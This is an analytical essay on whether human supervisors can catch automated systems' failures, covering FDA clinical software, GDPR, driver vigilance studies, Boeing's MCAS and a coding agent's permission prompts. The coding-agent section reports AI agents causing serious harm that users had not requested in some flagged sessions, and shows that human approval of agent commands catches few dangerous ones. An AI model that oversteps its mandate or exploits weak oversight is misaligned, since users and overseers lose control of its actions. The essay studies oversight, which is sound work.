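Adding a doctor helps software qualify for the exemption only if the doctor can independently judge its recommendations. The FDA therefore wants the software or its labelling to explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A program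 that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can be exempt from the device requirements, but one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours cannot. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance moved most of this concern about urgency into the condition on independent review.

These requirements cover much of what substantive oversight needs, but it is harder to guarantee that clinicians pay attention. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and says that some developers may need usability tests to confirm that their product permits independent review. But none of the four conditions requires a developer to measure how often clinicians reject a bad recommendation. The legal test is what the software is intended to let clinicians do. Doctors also have less to compare when software offers a single recommendation,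 but the FDA intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

### What IDx-DR had to show without one

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Before the trial, the developers froze the software and set accuracy targets that they had discussed with the FDA. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent centre graded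 separate, higher-quality images to establish who had the disease.

Of the 819 people with fully analysable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, it detected 87.2% of people with the disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. Eye doctors in three earlier studies had detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A nearly identical version had detected 97% on a laboratory dataset, so anyone relying on that result would have expected it to miss about 3% of cases, not 13%.

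Developers of exempt software don't have to run such a trial for the FDA before selling it. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a human, because IDx-DR analyses medical images and would have been a device even if an eye doctor had checked every result. A better comparison is between software that advises clinicians and software that gives the same advice directly to patients, because there the clinician's involvement alone can change whether the software counts as a device.

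The trial also shows that a study of manageable size can close some certification gaps. Nearly a quarter of the participants had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra people at higher risk, so a few hundred patients gave the program many chances to fail. Fatal crashes are far too rare to measure in a trial that small. An eye specialist would examine anyone the program flagged, so false alarms were relatively harmless. Missed cases were more serious because nobody else would look at those images.

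Once the route existed, others used it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies, with more than 1,200 patients, of a rival system made by AEYE Health. Many of the paper's authors work for the company. In 2023, the company behind IDx-DR returned to primary care to test a version for a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which enrolled patients at eight sites after the FDA had advised on its design. We would expect this pattern if a certification gap had been the real obstacle.

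### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

European data law gives organisations an incentive to add a person to a decision, however accurate the automated system is. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that doesn't want to depend on an exception could have an employee make the final decision. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a law chambers' commentary, notes that the word "solely" had long been a concern.

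In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it merely supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is already an automated decision. The judges reasoned that treating it as mere preparation would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. It would also leave the applicant unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

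Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows it. It is less clear how much independence would be enough, and the judges set no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about refusals, so a score that lenders often overrule might fall outside it.

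The ruling addresses how much influence a score has, which matters for the applicant's rights, but it does not establish whether the employee catches errors. A careless employee could appear independent by rejecting applicants at random.

Even a lender that can prove its system makes fewer mistakes than its staff would need one of the exceptions to let the system decide alone, so adding a person for this reason is not evidence of a certification gap.

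### When the operator takes the blame

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. Operators may be put in this position accidentally or intentionally.

Certification can help create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under American certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the interaction between autopilot and pilot. Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the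 airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then went silent because the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

The French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the design of the aircraft's feedback, and the crew's training and actions among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had done what its certification required, so under that framework only the pilot could have malfunctioned.

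Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame and does not study how regulators make approval decisions, but the example suggests how blame could affect them. Regulators may approve a system on the assumption that the pilot will cope. If the pilot does not, and investigators record the accident as pilot error, the accident is not counted as evidence against that assumption, so nobody has a reason to reconsider the approval.

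A human's presence doesn't always have this effect. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated to its technicians that no dose had gone through, so they could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the software. Elish contrasts this with highly publicised accidents, where the operator becomes an obvious target before anyone has examined the system.

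In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may have been partly to blame, since there was evidence that a television show was streaming on her phone. But her inattention doesn't explain why Uber relied on a person to watch a mostly reliable car for hours and brake in an emergency.

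*Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), a blog post on driving safety, suggests that designers keep a driver in some advanced Level 2 cars "to avoid and/or blame for crashes", but it offers no evidence of any company's intent. An earlier post on the same blog proposes a more useful standard. A carmaker whose advertisement shows drivers clapping along to a song while the car steers should have data showing that drivers can still recover from the worst steering error halfway through a clap.

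Removing the human can move liability to the manufacturer. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

### Why a human may still be the right choice

Adding a person can still make a system safer. An operator who catches 90% of failures prevents nine accidents out of ten, if they cause few of their own. The assessor's mistake in the worked example was to claim 99% without evidence. Giving credit for a backup is normal engineering. Becker and colleagues note that a braking fault that makes a car veer may get a lower ASIL if the driver still has working steering to correct it.

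People can also make up for gaps in a specification. A driver, for example, may recognise a hazard that the requirements leave out. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking a treatment recommendation against a guideline is in a far better position than the Air France crew, who had a little over four minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash. Even Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

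A supervised system can also gather evidence. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which describes a way to train eye-disease software with help from specialists, observes that autonomous screening gives more patients access but loses clinicians' continual feedback. Each correction shows the developer a case that the software got wrong. A takeover in a car is weaker evidence, because the driver may have intervened unnecessarily.

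In the worked example, a large fleet could quickly provide enough data to test how often operators catch dangerous failures. Ten thousand machines running 3,000 hours each would accumulate 30 million hours in a year and fail dangerously about 300 times. There would be about three accidents if the operators caught 99% of those failures, and about thirty if they caught 90%. Running the fleet for 3 million hours, or about five weeks, without an accident would be enough to reject a 90% catch rate with 95% confidence.

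The public bears the risk while the company finds out what share of failures operators catch. Starting with a hundred machines would keep expected accidents in the first year below one, even if operators caught only 90% of failures, but those machines would need ten years to reach 3 million hours. Whichever pace the regulator chooses, somebody must count the failures operators missed as well as those they caught, including misses that harmed no one. A company that has already won approval by assuming a 99% catch rate has little reason to look for misses unless the approval depends on it.

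## Can a person who only watches catch the machine's mistakes?

Catching 99% of a machine's mistakes is hard for someone whose only job is to watch. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people lose concentration at a radar screen. In Mackworth's "Clock Test", published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

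Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who do in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that automation leaves them two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over from it, and that a better machine makes them worse at both because they have less reason to pay attention and less practice at doing the job. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, which quotes Bainbridge, says later research has found reduced vigilance, poorer awareness of the situation and weaker motor skills.

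Psychologists call it "complacency" when a person monitors a machine less often than they should and misses its failures as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, and found that complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. Giving the operator nothing else to do might therefore reduce complacency, but it would also recreate the dull job that Mackworth's observers did badly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites findings of complacency in experts as well as novices, so experience does not reliably prevent it.

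### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

Experiments on visual search suggest that an operator's catch rate is not fixed, but falls when mistakes are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people looking for rarer targets inspect fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

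Some of this would happen even if attention never lapsed. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, assumes that every item leaves the observer with an impression of some strength, x. Bad items tend to leave stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two overlap. If a share p of the items are bad, an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should raise the alarm only when "bad" is the likelier explanation:

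p × f_bad(x) > (1 − p) × f_harmless(x)

Here f is how often each kind of item leaves that impression. As p falls, only stronger impressions satisfy the inequality, so more bad items get through. The table assumes that the impressions left by each kind of item follow bell curves of the same width, with their centres two standard deviations apart.

| Share of items that are bad | Bad items caught | Harmless items flagged |
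|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | Less than 0.001% |

The observer's eyesight is the same in every row. Real screeners know that missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so they should raise the alarm more readily and catch more than the table suggests, but with more false alarms. To catch 84% of bad items when only 2% are bad, this observer would have to flag about nine harmless items for every bad one.

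Trust makes the problem worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. Koopman gives a hypothetical example in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at each one, but hardly any driver will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row runs the thousandth.

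A safety assessment can go wrong when the machine improves. Suppose engineers improve a machine so that it fails once in a million hours instead of once in 100,000. If its operators relax and catch 90% of failures instead of 99%, the accident rate stays at one in 10 million hours. An assessment that still assumed 99% would put the rate at one in 100 million.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

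Many takeover experiments measure how quickly drivers respond to a request to take control. A Level 2 driver may get no such request and have to notice the problem unaided. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that most of the evidence on critical situations comes from cars that issue these requests.

Their own data come from two experiments on a Swedish test track, first reported in Victor and colleagues' *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In these experiments, 76 drivers each supervised a Volvo for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the drivers hit the object.

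The researchers had told 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and reminded them if they let go, but this made no difference to how the drivers responded. Reminders also kept drivers looking at the road, yet all 21 who crashed had their eyes on the object. Most of them had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so looking does matter, but seeing the object at the right moment wasn't enough to prevent a crash.

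The drivers who crashed did not understand that they had to act. Afterward, 95% of them said they had expected the car to deal with the object. All 76 drivers in the study had received instructions about the system's limits, and 60 had taken a detailed class that mentioned that drivers must handle objects in the lane. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they were asked after the crash, which may have influenced their answers.

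Everyone in these experiments supervised the automation, so the results don't show how many people would have crashed while driving normally. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compares supervised driving with manual driving. Drivers in hands-off Level 2 made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

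### A month with the car

On a test track, drivers know that someone is watching and may expect something to happen. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people using partial automation in their daily driving for a month.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of these studies. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a hands-on Level 2 system for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Volvo updated the software during the study, which split the volunteers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest software, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

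In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Autopilot checked their attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and about half went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent, while the number that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how soon they had to nudge the wheel, and they looked away more often around the time of the alerts, so the drop in escalations did not mean that they had become more attentive.

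Both studies were small and used older cars, but their results are consistent with survey data. *Habits, attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* surveyed 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems, and users of all three said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on.

Newer cars use cameras to track the driver's eyes, which should be harder to fool than a system that accepts a nudge of the steering wheel. In early 2024, two Fords in BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 mode, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The federal accident investigator's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026), reconstructs what the drivers were doing.

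In the five seconds before the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, over three glances. Each glance reset the countdown to a warning, so the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive. In the 30 seconds before the crash, the driver had received two warnings and spent 14 to 20 seconds looking away. Moments before the crash, another motorist had changed lanes to avoid the stationary car that the driver hit.

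In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested this in a similar car, the monitoring system recorded a person staring at the phone as looking through the windshield. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and speeding, so poor monitoring was only part of the cause.

Better rules could catch some of this behaviour. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, expects cars to warn drivers whose repeated glances away from the road add up to ten seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks ahead for two seconds. The San Antonio driver would probably have triggered this warning. But the rule still measures where people look, and people on the Swedish track hit the object while looking straight at it.

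Some evidence is more favourable to drivers. AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* found that Level 2 automation increased drivers' mental workload in an experiment, possibly because they paid more attention to their surroundings than when driving manually. However, people may concentrate harder during an experiment than on a routine commute, and a higher workload doesn't show that they caught more hazards.

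Crash records should eventually show whether a driver with a Level 2 system is safer than a driver without one. So far, IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its effect is hard to separate from that of other equipment. In a comparison of Nissan Rogues, crash rates for cars with and without the system differed most in the dark, but the cars with it were also more likely to have good headlights, which may explain some of the difference.

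### Approving an AI agent's commands

People now supervise software agents as well as cars. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

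Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it, any more than it could for a drone operator who rejects one strike in a thousand. Suppose a share b of commands are dangerous, and the user catches a share c of those and wrongly refuses a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

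share refused = b × c + (1 − b) × f

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who catches every dangerous command has an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than a person who catches none.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people engage with some requests, but they often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous command.

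A staged error provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being tested. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, a separate classifier that checks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

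Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so a person checking everything the classifier let through would have raised the overall catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would probably have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. For safety credit, the relevant catch rate is the 5% that people achieved on those commands, not their overall 13.6%.

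The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like Mackworth's decline, although people who click quickly also get through more requests, which might explain part of the difference. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

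Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already given up on approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company had measured how well its human supervisors performed and found that software did better, and it moved people out of most decisions without needing a regulator's approval.

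### What helps people catch more

Human performance can improve on these levels. Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour, so shorter watches should help, and an employer can schedule them. Employers can also train professional operators in simulators and check their work, which a carmaker can hardly do with its customers. But professional status guarantees little without such measures. Radiologists and baggage screeners are professionals, as was the Uber test driver in Arizona, and they have all missed things they were supposed to catch.

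Training seems to help most when people practise the response. The Swedish drivers had been told about objects in the lane, but many still expected the car to cope. Koopman argues that supervisors can do well when they expect a particular failure, have practised dealing with it and have plenty of time to react. A car that responds to nearly all traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that responds to none, because its driver stops watching for them.

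Alerts can work too, within limits. The Tesla drivers responded to most reminders within about three seconds, so the reminders changed what they did with their hands, though not always where they looked. Another approach is to leave the driver part of the task, as some Level 2 systems do by allowing small steering corrections without switching off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in difficult situations. These answers are self-reported, and the Swedish experiments found no benefit from hands on the wheel alone. Unlike resting a hand on the wheel, though, making small corrections requires a driver to follow the road.

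Staged errors can improve detection as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested several ways to help people find rare targets. Making them search more slowly did not help, nor did having them work in pairs, so a second operator may not catch what the first one misses. The only method that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. The bursts also produced more false alarms, as signal detection theory would predict if they made people more willing to report a target.

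### When an operator earns safety credit

Before an operator can earn safety credit, testers have to measure what share of failures the operator catches. They should stage failures during ordinary work, without warning and after long quiet periods. The staged failures should resemble those that get past the machine's other safeguards, since people may find these hardest to catch. Testers also need to count false alarms.

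The measured catch rate applies only while the conditions that produced it continue. If weekly staged failures keep operators alert, that alertness may fade once the assessor leaves and the staging stops. A software update that makes the machine more reliable can also lower the catch rate, so operators need retesting after such an update even if their own job hasn't changed.

The driver also needs enough time to act, and an average response time can hide the drivers who respond too late. On the Swedish track, 55 of 76 drivers (72%) avoided the object, well short of the 90% needed for a C2 controllability rating under ISO 26262. That standard applies to malfunctions, not to known limitations such as an object the car was never designed to detect, but the driver has to do the same thing in either case.

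This kind of evidence is much easier to collect for some systems than for others. A software company can insert a thousand fake commands into its permission requests without endangering anyone. Carmakers can't safely leave stationary cars on a motorway at night to see which drivers brake, so they have to rely on test tracks, simulators and records of real driving.

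## What do aviation rules assume about the pilot?

Failures are easier to stage safely in aviation than in carmaking, because airlines already train and test their pilots in simulators, where an aircraft maker can stage failures repeatedly. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, doesn't ask for figures on how often pilots catch a machine's mistakes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aircraft, considers it infeasible at present to put a probability on crew error. If pilots should recognise a failure and can deal with it without an excessive workload, the maker may assume that they will.

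### How severity sets the permitted failure rate

The guidance explains how to comply with section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Engineers list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and rate how serious each would be. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Rating | Effects | Highest permitted rate, per flight hour | Share of crews that could fail to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
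| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | All of them |

The last column, which is not part of the rule, is the catastrophic limit divided by each permitted rate. It gives the largest share of crews that could mishandle the failure and crash without the crash rate exceeding that limit.

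In rating a failure's severity, the FAA counts pilots' ability to recognise the failure and limit its effects as an "alleviating factor". A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody reacted can therefore be rated major rather than catastrophic if the maker expects the crew to react. It may then happen 10,000 times as often, and it is exempt from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Under the car standard ISO 26262, engineers who want credit for the driver have to claim that 90% or 99% of drivers would cope. Aircraft makers don't have to state a percentage, although if a failure happened as often as the major rating allows, 9,999 crews in 10,000 would need to handle it to keep catastrophes within the permitted rate.

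The one-in-a-billion limit began as a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed aircraft systems for a tenth of them, so they allowed one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, which limited each failure to one per billion hours. Since no practical test could confirm such a rate, engineers rely on redundancy, data on component failures and disciplined development. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability alone as proof if experience shows that the failure can happen.

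### What the autopilot rule demands

Section 25.1329 covers the autopilot, and the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) put it into its present form. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the online text of the rule, requires each pilot to have a quick-disconnect control on the control wheel. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual warning and a sound that they can't confuse with any other in the cockpit. A normal disconnection may disturb the flight path only slightly. Even after a failure, recovery must not take exceptional skill, strength or alertness. Pushing against the controls while the autopilot is flying must not create a hazard.

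These are better conditions than the drivers on the Swedish test track had, because their car gave no warning. Under the rule, a malfunctioning autopilot must not put dangerous loads on the aircraft or send it dangerously off course, but this requirement "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time."

An early FAA circular (1965) allowed three seconds before the pilot reacted in climb, cruise or descent, and one second on a low approach. The FAA based these delays on the operating procedures of the day, which required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. But Mackworth's experiments had already given reason to doubt that people could keep up such monitoring.

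### MCAS and the four-second pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

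Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, immediately counter it and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and turning a wheel by hand. According to the House Transportation Committee's investigation of the aircraft, FAA guidance presumes that pilots will complete this procedure within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists the four-second response as one of the reasons for the major rating.

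Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but it didn't simulate the broken angle-of-attack sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that a faulty sensor reading sets off, including a "stick shaker" that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

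In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot dealt with the runaway in about four seconds, with help from a colleague, while another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should adopt the catastrophic rating, assuming that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough. The simulated manoeuvre was a tightening turn, which is more demanding than normal flight, and Boeing settled on a hazardous rating for that case.

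Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second finding. The House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it, although at least four of the Boeing employees who prepared, reviewed or received the documents had authority to act on the FAA's behalf. The project's chief engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he hadn't known about the slow response, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

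Others at Boeing had raised the last two problems. In December 2015, one engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments, engineers discussed what a faulty sensor might do. They decided against a redesign because they expected the crew to manage with familiar techniques. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and pilots had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation. By then Boeing had given MCAS more power over the stabiliser. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after this change and kept its hazard rating. But Aviation Week reports that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments. Perhaps Boeing repeated the simulator evaluation but not the full analysis.

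### What three crews did

In October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew countered it several times, noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and switched off its motor. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The same aircraft took off on 29 October with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had chosen not to tell them.

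Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to describe the failure in the flight manual and told pilots to leave the motor switched off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same failure. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the plane crashed. MCAS activated once more, and the crash killed 157 people.

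Only one of the three crews coped. At its highest permitted failure rate, a major rating could tolerate one crew in 10,000 failing to cope. If that were the true share, two failures in three attempts would have a probability of about three in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the true share, but enough to reject one in 10,000.

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports the FAA's own estimate, made after the first crash, that MCAS could cause 15 more over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software alone. The House committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, criticised the FAA as too optimistic for assuming that 99 crews in 100 would follow its instructions and react within ten seconds. Even that assumption implied a failure rate of one in 100, a hundred times higher than one in 10,000. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on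 new software.

### What the investigators found, and what changed

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect 737 MAX pilots. None of the three crews involved, including the one that landed, had responded as Boeing assumed. The investigators compared the accidents to Air France Flight 447, in which a series of failure messages had also left the crew unable to identify the problem. They were concerned that the FAA still used the same assessment process for other aircraft, and did not analyse whether the MAX pilots had made mistakes.

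Their seven recommendations included making manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and developing validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. They also wanted cockpits that show pilots which action to take first. An international panel of regulators, quoted by the House committee, found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The panel cited a reaction time of three seconds and the committee cited four, perhaps because the committee's figure includes a second to notice the fault. CBS News reports that Boeing has acknowledged its assumptions about response times were wrong.

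In 2020, Congress passed a certification reform law that added a section called *Pilot training requirements* to the U.S. Code. The section bars the FAA from approving a new airliner design until the maker shows that it has used realistic pilot response times. These must be based on test data or other technical validation, and reflect the scientific consensus among human-factors experts. But the ban starts only after the FAA issues regulations under another part of the law, so passing the law did not by itself change what a maker had to prove.

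The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* says the same law requires makers to disclose safety-critical information to the agency. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* explains that the FAA must also evaluate proposed training with airline pilots of varying experience from American and foreign carriers. Test pilots poorly represent the people who will fly the aircraft, and even one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

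The FAA revised its safety-assessment guidance in August 2024. Makers should now check that pilots will recognise an alert and can be expected to act in time, using simulators in complex cases. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. These are improvements, and a maker that followed them would have simulated the broken sensor. However, once the crew's response passes these checks, the guidance still lets the maker treat it as certain to succeed, even if the crew would only probably cope.

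Manufacturers have started to publish the missing methods. *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), lists the association's publications on predicting crew errors, and GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose representative pilots. If the industry can select representative pilots and stage realistic failures, it could also report what share of those pilots cope, at least for failures that need a prompt response.

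None of this shows that a certification gap reduced the MAX's autonomy, since the aircraft would have had two pilots whatever rating MCAS received. The assumption about those pilots made it possible to approve a less robust design, because a catastrophic rating would have ruled out dependence on one sensor.

### Landing when the pilot can't see

Automatic landing developed in the opposite way, because in thick fog the pilot can't be the backup. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a flight with paying passengers. Fog regularly closed London's airports, so the airline had good reason to want the system.

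European rules allow landings when visibility along the runway is as low as about 75 metres. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers that distance in roughly one second. If the autopilot failed just above the ground, the pilots would have almost nothing to steer by and no time to work out what had happened.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of landing system. A fail-passive system disconnects after a failure and leaves the aircraft stable, but a pilot must then land it or climb away, so the system can be used only when there is enough visibility for the pilot to take over. A fail-operational system can lose a component near the ground and still complete the landing, so it can be used in thicker fog. The Trident did this with three autopilot channels, so that two could override a faulty third.

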